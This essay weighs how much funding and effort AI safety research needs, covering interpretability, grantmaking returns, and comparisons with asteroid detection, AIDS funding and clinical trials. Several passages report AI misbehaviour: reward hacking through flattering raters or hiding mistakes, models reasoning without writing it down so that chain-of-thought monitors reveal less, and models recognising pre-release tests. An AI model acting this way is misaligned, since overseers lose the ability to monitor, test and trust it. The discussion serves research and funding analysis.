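By METR's reasoning, the low rating is poor evidence that researchers have closed any of the field's open problems. The models of 2015 posed even less risk of this kind, and nobody would credit safety research for that. Limited capability also stops being a reason for low risk once models improve. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold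 for automating AI research.

It is also getting harder to tell how limited the models are. They now score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests can no longer register improvement. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. If she is right, judges can't yet tell whether anyone has solved the most important problem on the list.

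### Why interpretability researchers changed their aim

Interpretability has more papers than any other topic in Silva's safety class. For years, its most ambitious researchers hoped to read a neural network the way a programmer reads code.

One obstacle is that single neurons rarely have a single meaning. *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Using combinations lets a model store far more concepts than it has neurons, since even 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. People could not map so many combinations by hand, so researchers trained smaller AI systems to find them, with some early success.

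A dictionary of concepts still doesn't explain how the model uses them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a difficulty that would remain even if the dictionary were perfect. The concepts have to share a narrow channel inside the model, so two unrelated concepts can appear strongly connected. Anthropic's researchers had already seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of words and word fragments because the two concepts never occurred together. To find out which connections matter, Turner and colleagues trained a model with one layer, whereas the models people use every day have many.

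In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had stopped making a complete account of a model's mechanisms its main focus, partly because such an account had proved difficult to obtain. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at a higher level. Developers' new needs were as much a reason for the change. They want to catch misbehaviour as it happens and to find out after an incident why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

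*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the methods behind this change. The method describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, which a safety team can use without knowing how every part of the model works. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

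Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. If a 2020 list of open problems had included "explain fully how a large model works", it would be fair to say today that two leading teams have set that problem aside unsolved.

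Some people think that interpretability attracted too many researchers. *The Story So Far* describes excitement after the early results and tens of millions of dollars coming in. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that too many junior researchers were choosing it over other technical work, and that even complete success would leave much of the danger in place. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has lowered his expectations. He used to see a low chance that the work would be an enormous success, and now sees a high chance that it will be moderately useful.

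*Monitoring concepts*, an entry in a review of safety research agendas, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on monitors that need little compute and look for hidden misalignment in a model's internal activity. That is 8% to 17% of McAleese's figure of 600 technical researchers, for one branch of the topic. It is unclear whether this is enough. It may be a lot for a method that can't yet serve as the main defence, or very little if, as Lindsey fears, models' written reasoning is becoming less informative.

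The change of aim suggests that full reverse-engineering had received more effort than its results justified. It is weaker evidence that interpretability as a whole had, because the same teams also developed the tools that companies now use. Half as many people might have developed those tools just as quickly, but nobody has tested this.

### How research directions begin and end

A topic can disappear from the safety agenda because researchers solved it, because everyone adopted it, or because its supporters left.

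Training models on human feedback is the clearest case of adoption. In 2017 safety researchers showed that a system could learn a goal from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Developers later made this a standard way of training chatbots. A search for papers on the method and its successors returns 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, but few people now think of it mainly as safety research.

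This problem was closed in the sense that a chatbot will now usually do what its user asks, and it might look closed to anyone who read only the safety agenda. But the solution also brought reward hacking into products that millions of people use, because a model that learns from people's ratings can learn to please the rater, for example by flattering them or hiding a mistake.

Agent foundations became marginal for other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to mathematical work on idealised agents in 2013, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Interest faded as it became clear that the most capable systems would be large neural networks, and in 2024 the institute moved its focus to communications and policy. Its original questions remain unanswered. The Future of Humanity Institute, which did much of the early philosophical work on existential risk, also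 closed in 2024.

A research direction can also continue elsewhere after a company disbands the team working on it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to supervise systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, to be used over four years. The company disbanded the team ten months later, after its two leaders left. Researchers elsewhere continued to work on the problem, which appears on the 2016 list as "scalable oversight".

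New directions also keep appearing. Work on controlling models that may be untrustworthy took shape around 2023, and research on models deliberately trained to misbehave grew quickly in 2024. Neither had its own entry in 2016, when no system was capable enough to make the work practical. So a decline in research on a topic is weak evidence that the problem has been closed, and growth often means that better models have only recently made the problem possible to study.

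### What mathematics has that safety lacks

It is much clearer when a problem in mathematics has been closed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

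Many of those problems had been on record for years, so nobody could reword them to fit the answer. About 45% of the papers also came with code that lets a computer check every step of the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. But people can find an error in a proof and agree that it is one, and a correct proof stays correct however capable the next model is.

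Few safety problems have these advantages. Safety researchers want to know whether a system will behave acceptably in situations nobody has thought of yet. That question is less precise than a mathematical conjecture, partly because people disagree about what is acceptable. Even if a system passes a thousand tests, it could fail the next one. Some practical problems have a measurable goal, such as finding a given share of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, but nobody knows how to estimate what share of a model's dangerous behaviours testers have found.

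Unlike proofs, safety solutions also have to withstand attempts to get around them. When a company blocks old jailbreaks, people look for new ones. Training can unintentionally create a similar pressure, because a model that scores higher by exploiting a loophole will tend to learn to exploit it.

Problems that seemed under control can reopen as models become more capable. For a while, developers could catch much misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought therefore reveals less than it used to. Pre-release tests have also weakened because models can recognise them more often.

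A problem should be called solved only under stated conditions. A useful record would list, for each problem, the most capable model on which a solution had held up and when independent testers had last tried to break it. Some problems would reopen when a new model came out, and the number reopened each year would be as informative about the state of the field as the number closed.

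## What does the next dollar or researcher now achieve?

A donor with $1 million to give needs to know how much another $1 million of work would reduce the risk, which is its marginal return. The numbers of papers, researchers and solved problems, and the size of budgets, matter here only as evidence of that return.

Nobody can directly observe what the next dollar or researcher achieves. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some Stanford-affiliated students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It grew into MATS, a training programme whose first group had five fellows. Hazell (2026) writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that MATS now trains several groups of about 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

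That looks like an excellent return, but it took years to appear. Nobody knows how many of those alumni would have entered the field anyway, and there is no agreed way to estimate how much a trained researcher reduces risk. The example also comes from the funder's own chief executive, who had reason to pick a grant that had gone well.

### Clues from proposals, applicants and budgets

The closest substitute for the marginal return is the quality of the best proposal a funder turns down, because the funder would pay for that proposal if it had slightly more to spend. Hazell, who made AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years, regularly saw the team reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them waiting too long, because it lacked the staff to assess them.

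This suggests high returns, but a proposal that nobody has properly assessed may be worse than it looks. The best rejected proposal can also understate the return on more money, which may be best spent on a project that nobody has proposed. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient, where he is a managing director, sees a need for dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, but hasn't received good applications for many of them.

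Another sign of falling returns is that the weakest project a funder accepts gets worse from year to year. But AI safety funders rarely put a number on their minimum bar. Coefficient does so in global health, where it wants each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It doesn't use this measure for AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in that field mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants.

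Coefficient's technical safety team has come closest to testing whether its bar has fallen. The team tripled its staff in about a year and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and it judged that the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic in yearly spending, the last dollar in 2025 should have achieved less than a third as much as the last dollar in 2024. However, the team was judging its own grants, most of them too recent to have produced results, and it may have been working through a backlog of good projects.

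The number of applicants per training place is easier to measure. MATS admits 4% to 7% of its applicants, so 14 to 25 people compete for each place. This ratio may overstate how many more good researchers a larger programme could train, because the same people often apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to five programmes with 50 places each, every programme rejects 95% of its applicants even though there is a place for one person in four. One job-seeker complained under Muehlhauser's post that organisations encourage people who doubt their own suitability to apply, which would inflate the ratio further. And if MATS is short of mentors, more money won't immediately create more places.

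Organisations can also say what they would do with more money. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, told Muehlhauser that he could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use. He couldn't understand why money would go unspent while such groups still wanted more.

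Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might have a funding gap because it wanted to depend less on Coefficient, because its plans had grown since its last grant, or because Coefficient hadn't had time to review it. The extra work might also do some good, but too little to meet Coefficient's bar. Returns have fallen if the work is below the bar, whereas an organisation waiting for a review might achieve as much with its next dollar as with its last. Organisations have reason to ask for money in both cases, so a request doesn't show whether returns have fallen.

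It would also help to know whether refused projects find money elsewhere, because if they usually do, one funder's extra dollar changes little. 80,000 Hours thinks this is less common than people assume, because promising projects can be hard to spot and a second funder may arrive too late. For example, Coefficient gave seed funding to two researchers leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

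A project that finds no money may be a bad one that several funders refused for good reasons. When a second funder supports a project that the first refused, it has less left for its own next-best project. The loss from the first refusal is then whatever the second funder gave up, which is even harder to trace.

### What grantmakers think is scarce

A field may have unspent money because it has too few grantmakers, rather than because it has run out of good projects. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. He expects a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million.

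Hazell estimates, with low confidence, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If donors give the expected $1.8 billion in 2026, each of them will be responsible for $30 million to $60 million on average.

Marcus Abramovitch, a reader of Muehlhauser's post, wasn't sure grantmakers were in short supply. He divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than the resulting 28 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that he should count everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. She added that creating a new organisation takes far longer than renewing a grant. Abramovitch answered that the shortage might only mean there was a lot of money, in which case some grantmakers should perhaps do research or policy work themselves.

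His explanation also fits the evidence. If money grows much faster than the staff who assess grants, funders will feel short of staff whether the remaining projects are excellent or mediocre. Another reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less. Hazell replied in June 2026 that funders generally were already less rigorous than a year earlier. Less rigor could lower the quality of grants, or merely save time on the obvious ones.

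Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited funding over the previous year or two. But he also said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" to find so few excellent projects ready to start.

Both can be true if most good projects need someone to identify the gap, find a founder and help design the work. Muehlhauser's team now does more of this and has closed an open call for proposals to free up staff. Under these conditions, another dollar given to Coefficient might achieve little this year, while another capable grantmaker or founder might achieve a lot. Anyone estimating the marginal return therefore has to specify which resource is being added.

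These accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, Hazell was encouraging people to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours receives most of its funding from Coefficient. But they also know things that outsiders don't, including which proposals their organisations turned down.

Some people who advise donors on AI policy say research nonprofits have plenty of money but advocacy doesn't. American donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but the law limits how much those charities can lobby. Gifts to groups without this limit aren't deductible. Good Ventures, Coefficient's main backer, faces severe legal limits on supporting these groups. The people making this argument often work on advocacy themselves.

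Coefficient's figures also suggest that the return depends on who is giving. It has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety for Good Ventures, because it is badly placed to fund those projects itself. So even if Coefficient has nearly run out of good uses for its own money, other donors may still have some.

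### When money arrives faster than a field can use it

A field that has reached its absorptive capacity this year may still have high returns over the next five.

Suppose a field can use $1 billion well this year and, by training people and founding organisations, can use 40% more each year after that. Over five years it can use about $11 billion. If donors give $2 billion this year and recipients rush to spend it, half is wasted. If recipients save half for next year, when the field can use $1.4 billion, the saved billion may do as much good as the first. Waiting wouldn't help if the field had run out of useful things to do.

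To test whether a field is held back by limited capacity or diminishing returns, funders can hire more staff and give organisations time to grow. If capacity is the problem, the backlog of good projects should shrink and money should move faster without a fall in quality. If the weakest funded projects keep getting worse anyway, diminishing returns are more likely.

Jeff Kaufman, who leads a biosecurity project, argued for giving early because AI wealth is expected to increase later donations. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he imagines having $200,000 for a charity that will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. He could give it all now or split it evenly between the years. The second $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% this year but only 1% next year. If returns are logarithmic in each year's funding, it would do nearly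 nine times as much good this year.

Kaufman also argued from experience that programmes take time to grow, so early gifts are especially valuable if they prepare organisations to use later ones. He noted that Anthropic could fail, or that its staff might have to wait a long time to sell shares or might prefer to fund other things. When he wrote in December 2025, the median forecast on a prediction market was that Anthropic would list on the stock market in June 2027. It listed sooner, although staff often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell.

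One reader replied that large funders should already have shifted money between years until a dollar did about as much good in each. It would be a bit surprising if they had badly misjudged this. The objection is weaker if funders can't spend more now because they lack the staff to assess more grants.

Expanding early can also backfire. In 2022 a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, greatly increased the money available for AI safety, and some people left their jobs to start new organisations. FTX collapsed within months. More people were then competing for roughly the old amount of money, so funders could be more selective.

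A crash in AI companies' share prices could have a similar effect, but it would also change the problem donors face. One person who replied to the questions Chen published in November 2026 thought that rapid self-improvement by AI systems would probably be much less imminent after a crash. Chen agreed, but noted that a crash could have other causes, such as a government shutting Anthropic down in favour of another company's chatbot. Donors who save in AI shares will have the most to give if AI keeps advancing quickly, which may also be when their money is most needed.

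### What the logarithmic rule implies

Coefficient alone plans to give more than 100 times as much in 2026 as all donors gave to AI safety in 2017, and the main donors together are expected to give almost 200 times as much. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, a dollar in 2026 should therefore achieve between 1/200 and 1/100 of what it achieved in 2017.

Researchers can now study systems that hack and deceive, which in 2017 they mostly had to imagine. If that made their work ten times as productive, and the approach of very capable AI made it five times as urgent, the two changes together would offset a 50-fold fall in the value of a dollar. A 2026 dollar would then be worth about a quarter as much as a 2017 dollar. Both multipliers are invented, but they show how large the changes would have to be to cancel most of the fall.

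Donors also can't tell from the fall alone whether to stop giving. If a dollar given in 2017 did 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on their next-best cause, a dollar given in 2026 would still do about five times as much good as one spent on that cause.

Yearly spending may be the wrong number, though, because the model behind the rule is based on all the effort so far. Suppose donors had given a total of $30 million by the end of 2017 and will have given $3.5 billion by the end of 2026. The $30 million is a guess based on the small sums known for the early years, and the $3.5 billion is consistent with public estimates of the total for mid-2026.

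| Measure of funding | 2017 | 2025 | 2026 | Value of a 2026 dollar compared with 2017 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given during the year | $9M | $541M | $1,780M | 1/198 | 30% |
| Given in total by the end of the year | $30M | $1,720M | $3,500M | 1/117 | 49% |

The choice between yearly and cumulative spending makes only a modest difference over nine years, because the two figures grow at similar rates when funding grows steadily. The gap is wider over one year, and would be wider still if donations fell back to $541 million in 2027. A dollar would then be over three times as valuable as in 2026 based on yearly spending, but 13% less valuable based on cumulative spending.

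Cumulative spending is the better measure for most research, because people can still build on a discovery from 2019. Yearly spending suits work that has to be repeated, such as testing new models or lobbying over a bill. Kaufman's argument also depends on the choice of measure. His $100,000 adds the same amount to the total by the end of next year whether he gives it this year or next. If only the total mattered, the main benefit of giving early would be getting results sooner. His case is stronger if early money buys something that later money can't, such as time to train staff.

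The answer changes again if researchers have to finish the work by a deadline, because the chance of success then depends on the total research done by that date. A dollar spent in 2017 then adds about as much to that chance as a dollar spent in 2026, so the value of a dollar hasn't fallen a hundredfold. Donors in 2017 may instead have overestimated it because they didn't foresee how much money would follow.

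Future giving matters for the same reason. If donors gave $5 billion a year from 2027 to 2031, the total would reach $28.5 billion. An extra dollar would then raise the chance of success only about an eighth as much as it would if no more money were coming.

The rule implies that the value of another researcher has fallen less than the value of another dollar. If there were about 50 technical researchers in 2016 and 600 in 2025, another researcher was worth about a twelfth as much in 2025 as in 2016. Donations grew about sixtyfold between 2017 and 2025, so another dollar was worth about a sixtieth as much. This fits the grantmakers' view that people have become scarcer relative to money.

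### Measuring the return directly

Medical research funders have better ways to estimate what a grant adds. Suppose a funder scores 200 applications and funds those above a certain line. Projects just above and just below the line should be almost equally good, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the grant. The comparison also measures the return at the edge of the budget, where it matters most.

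*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes one such study, by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren. Using records of training and standard grant proposals submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000, they compared the later publications of applicants who did and didn't win grants. They found that a standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. One possible reason they gave was that applicants who missed out often found other funding.

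Most of the grant winners' papers would have appeared anyway, so a funder that credited them all to its grants would greatly exaggerate its return. But a publication count can't show whether a grant made the papers better.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) looked at papers' influence as well as their number. It compared scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant early in their careers. Funding doesn't always follow the score, so the study used the score to estimate each applicant's chance of getting a grant. It repeated the comparison for applicants within 5, 10 and 25 points of the funding cutoff. Scores bunching on one side of the cutoff could have meant that somebody was manipulating them, but the study found no significant sign of this.

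Scientists who narrowly missed a grant and stayed active were later more likely to publish highly cited papers than those who narrowly won one. A setback may push some people to do better work, and part of the difference could arise if less promising scientists left after a rejection, so the result doesn't show that grants harm science. A funder would need to track rejected applicants as well as winners to notice this pattern.

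Another option is to compare scientists who receive different amounts of funding. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* describes two studies that estimated how much each additional dollar added to publications and citation impact at different funding levels. One used direct costs and the other total costs, which include overheads. Since a dollar of direct costs corresponds to about $1.50 in total, leaving out overheads makes the return look about 50% higher. Well-funded scientists may also differ from others in ability or field, so this method is worse than using a funding line to isolate the effect of money.

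AI safety funders could compare projects just above and just below the funding line in large calls, where, according to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker may have 500 projects to consider. This wouldn't work for an organisation that a grantmaker helped create, because there is no similar organisation just below the line.

A lottery gives a cleaner comparison. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* explains that reviewers usually remove weak proposals first, and the funder then draws from the strong ones until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major funder to do this, in 2013. The British foundation Wellcome first used partial randomisation in 2023, in a scheme offering institutions up to £1 million each. *The Luck of the Draw* (Lewis-Wilson, Towers and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee first sorted the applications into three categories.

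Funders often discuss lotteries as a fairer or cheaper way to choose which research to fund. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* outlines a trial that would compare a lottery with ordinary committee decisions by measuring how much health patients gain per pound spent. To estimate marginal returns, a funder would instead compare applicants who won the lottery with those who lost.

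Small grants that help people move into AI safety would suit this method, because funders make many of them and they are fairly similar. Suppose that three years later, 60% of the funded applicants and 40% of the rejected ones work in the field. Every five grants would then have added one researcher, so if each grant were $50,000, each added researcher would cost $250,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight with 30 people in each group, and about one time in 200 with 100 in each. Funders would still have to judge how much good the extra researchers did.

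Some applicants may refuse to let a lottery decide their careers. Those who lose may find money elsewhere, in which case comparing them with the winners would still show what that funder's money added, but not what the work itself achieved.

Large, unusual grants are too rare to evaluate with a lottery or a funding line. Funders could instead write down what they expect from each grant before making it, then ask independent judges to score the results several years later. The judges should also review rejected projects, ideally without knowing which projects were funded.

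Coefficient has the records to start such a review, having made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. One reader of Muehlhauser's post called Coefficient's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. The judges would need to be able to give negative scores to grants that did harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach.

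Keeping better records of refusals would be cheaper than any of these studies. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why organisations that Coefficient hadn't fully funded still had funding gaps. If funders also recorded whether those organisations later found money, and how long it took, they could see how much of the unfunded work was good but waiting for an assessor, and how much didn't meet their standards.

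## How have other fields decided that attention was enough?

AI safety funders haven't named a point at which they would stop adding money. People in other fields have sometimes had to say how much was enough, because Congress wanted a target, a funder had to divide a budget, or doctors had to decide whether another trial was worth running.

### Asteroids: how many are left to find?

In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than one kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe if they hit Earth. Amy Mainzer, who worked on NASA's WISE space telescope, announced in September 2011 that astronomers had met the goal (JPL, *WISE Finds Fewer Asteroids near Earth*, 2011). They knew of 911 of an estimated 981 such asteroids, or 93%, which left about 70 to find (JPL, *WISE Revises Numbers of Asteroids Near Earth*).

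The total has to be an estimate because some asteroids haven't been discovered. *Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) describes a method that also works for wildlife. Astronomers check what share of a survey's detections are objects they already knew about. If 186 out of 200 detections are repeats, the catalogue is about 93% complete, and 911 known asteroids imply a total of about 980.

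This simple version is too optimistic when some asteroids are easier to see than others, because the easy ones are more likely to be in the catalogue and to turn up again. Small errors matter too. *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* explains that earlier estimates used brightness figures rounded to one decimal place, which put some asteroids in the wrong size group. Correcting this cut the estimated number of large asteroids still to find from 100 to under 40, according to Behind the Black's *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids*.

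The 2011 judgement has held up well. *NEOMOD2* (Nesvorny, 2024) puts the total at 936 ± 29. Even if the true number were 965, the 911 asteroids known in 2011 would be 94% of it.

By then Congress had already set a harder goal, telling NASA in 2005 to find 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. A NASA team had proposed a similar target in 2003, but only for potentially hazardous objects (SpaceRef, *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report*, 2003). NASA cites an estimate that finishing the catalogue Congress asked for would remove 99% of the risk to people from undetected asteroids. So the target was tied to the danger, although finding an asteroid doesn't by itself stop it.

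NASA missed the deadline by a long way, and estimates of its progress vary:

| Date of estimate | Share of 140-metre objects found | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 10% | NASA's auditors, in 2014 |
| September 2014 | 24% | NASA's auditors, in 2025 |
| 2023 | 38% | Grav and colleagues |
| 2024 | 47% | *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* |
| April 2025 | 45% | NASA |

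The 10% figure comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*. The office's later audit, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), gives 24% for the same month, so the share can change a great deal without anyone finding another asteroid. Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023) calculated their 38% in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* by modelling what past and current surveys should have found.

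*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) counts 11,186 known asteroids of this size. If they are 47% of the total, astronomers need to find about 10,200 more to reach 90%. NASA has said that its mostly ground-based surveys find 500 a year, and at that rate this would take about 20 years.

New telescopes should speed up the search. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey will detect about 72% of these objects. Grav and colleagues expect the catalogue to be about 76% complete after five years of observations by NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that NASA plans to launch by June 2028. The auditors report that NEO Surveyor should help meet the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years of operation, or by about 2040 if it launches on time. NASA was still assembling the telescope in October (NASA, 2026).

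The usual indicators, budget and headcount, would have been a poor guide to this progress. NASA's asteroid programme had a budget of only $4 million in fiscal year 2009, when the search for the largest asteroids was nearly finished, and $40 million in 2014, after it had met that goal. Its observation budget was almost the same in 2025, at $41 million, although the share of 140-metre objects found had nearly doubled. The office had one full-time civil servant in both 2014 and May 2025.

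Measures of output can also mislead. *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026) reports that astronomers catalogued their 40,000th near-Earth asteroid in 2026. Most of the 40,000 are too small to count towards either goal. Counting papers has a similar weakness, because astronomers can write any number of papers about asteroids they have already found.

### AIDS: when a fixed share stops making sense

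For more than 20 years, NIH, the US medical research agency, reserved about 10% of its budget for AIDS research. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS* traces the rule to an agreement with Congress in the early 1990s, when most patients survived less than a year after diagnosis. By 2015 the reserve was about $3 billion a year.

The main complaint about the rule guaranteeing AIDS a share of NIH funding was that the money no longer matched the suffering. No other disease had such a guarantee. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015) reproduces a feature from that November about critics who noted that AIDS got a larger share of the funding than diseases that did more harm in the United States, such as heart disease. NIH's director, Francis Collins, had told a member of Congress that the agency was ready to drop the rule.

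Collins had already started changing what the money could pay for. In August 2015 NIH published a list of priorities, summarised in VUMC's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research*, that included vaccines, other ways to prevent infection, and treatments that were less toxic and easier to take. Collins explained in his *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* that from fiscal year 2016 only projects in these areas would be eligible for AIDS money. In December 2015 NIH ended the 10% rule.

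Supporters of AIDS research had good arguments against a large cut. In its budget request for 2017, the NIH Office of AIDS Research called the programme one of NIH's most successful investments and said its discoveries had also helped patients with many other diseases. The Office argued that NIH still had to look for ways to prevent and eventually cure AIDS.

Current harm is also an awkward measure for a disease that research has made treatable. If a drug halves the number of deaths, the disease will seem to deserve half as much research, even if patients need the drug for life and new infections continue. AIDS also looks like a much larger problem if you count people outside the United States.

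The first changes to spending were modest. KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research* reports that NIH planned to redirect $65 million of AIDS grants that year towards ending the epidemic. That money was about 2% of the set-aside and would stay within AIDS research. The bigger effect was on future increases. NIH's budget rose by $2 billion to $32 billion in fiscal year 2016, according to *NIH FY 2016 Funding* (2015), an update from AST, a society of transplant specialists. Under the old 10% rule, about $200 million of that increase would have gone to AIDS research.

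It is hard to say whether the judgement was right, because NIH never defined how much progress would mean that AIDS research had enough funding. It decided only that the amount should not be set as a fixed share of its budget.

While the rule lasted, the size of the AIDS budget was almost useless as a measure of need, because it grew when Congress gave NIH more money, whether or not researchers had better ideas. The number of papers and scientists would probably have grown with it. All three would have made the area look well supplied without showing whether vaccine research, for example, had too little. A fixed share of funding for AI safety could cause the same problem if nobody decided in advance when to review it.

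### Neglected diseases: would a company pay for this anyway?

G-FINDER is an annual survey of spending on research and development for neglected diseases. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) sets out the survey's three criteria for including a disease. The disease must disproportionately affect people in low- and middle-income countries, new products must be needed, and the market must be too small to attract research by private companies.

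None of the criteria sets a funding threshold. A disease could receive a billion dollars from governments and still qualify, and an expert committee could remove a disease that kills many people if companies had started competing for the market.

The committee also applies the criteria to each type of product separately. Policy Cures Research's *R&D needs for global health* gives the example of pneumonia. G-FINDER leaves out spending on pneumonia drugs because the drugs have a large enough market, but it counts spending on some pneumonia vaccines, depending on the strain and age group, so asking whether pneumonia research as a whole is neglected would be misleading.

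The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of neglected tropical diseases. To qualify, a disease has to affect mainly poor people in the tropics, receive little research compared with the harm it does, and be controllable with existing public health measures. The last condition makes the list useful for planning campaigns but less useful as a measure of neglect, since it could exclude a disease that nobody has found a way to fight.

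Policy Cures Research (2024) welcomed a rise in industry funding but noted that it was hard to reconcile with the survey's definition of a neglected disease, which requires companies to have no commercial incentive. Growing concern that tropical diseases would spread to rich countries might have prompted some of the funding. If so, a disease could stop being neglected because people in rich countries had begun to fear it, even if nothing had changed for those who already had it.

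Changing the list of what a funding survey covers could make funding appear to rise or fall when spending hasn't changed. Policy Cures Research's *G-FINDER health area and product inclusions over time* records what the survey covered each year, so users can check whether a trend is real. The people who count AI safety papers have no shared record of this kind, which is one reason their totals are hard to compare.

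Funding totals alone would be a confusing measure of attention to these diseases. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), the survey's report for 2023, found total funding of $4.17 billion. That is more than twice what donors are expected to give to AI safety in 2026, yet nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. The total also hides large differences between diseases. Tanguy's *Shortfall in research funding for the most neglected diseases* (2021) points out that the most neglected diseases received only 8.5% of the funding in 2019. Tanguy works for DNDi, a nonprofit that develops drugs for such diseases and would benefit if priorities changed. A count of researchers or papers would hide the same differences unless someone broke it down by disease.

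Comparing research funding with disease burden goes a step further, because it lets funders identify which diseases get less than their burden warrants. Suppose one disease causes the loss of 10 million years of healthy life each year and gets $100 million of research, while another causes the loss of 1 million years and gets $50 million. The first gets $10 for each lost year and the second gets $50. This ratio is good evidence of unequal treatment but much weaker evidence about where the next dollar would do the most good, because the first disease may have no promising treatments to test, while the second may be one trial away from a vaccine.

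### Clinical trials: when the answer stops changing

Medical researchers can sometimes name the date by which a question had been studied enough. They use a method that a team led by Tom Chalmers and Fred Mosteller named "cumulative meta-analysis" in 1992. They combine the results of all trials of a treatment in the order they appeared, recalculating the average effect after each one. The average may eventually stabilize, after which further trials only make it more precise.

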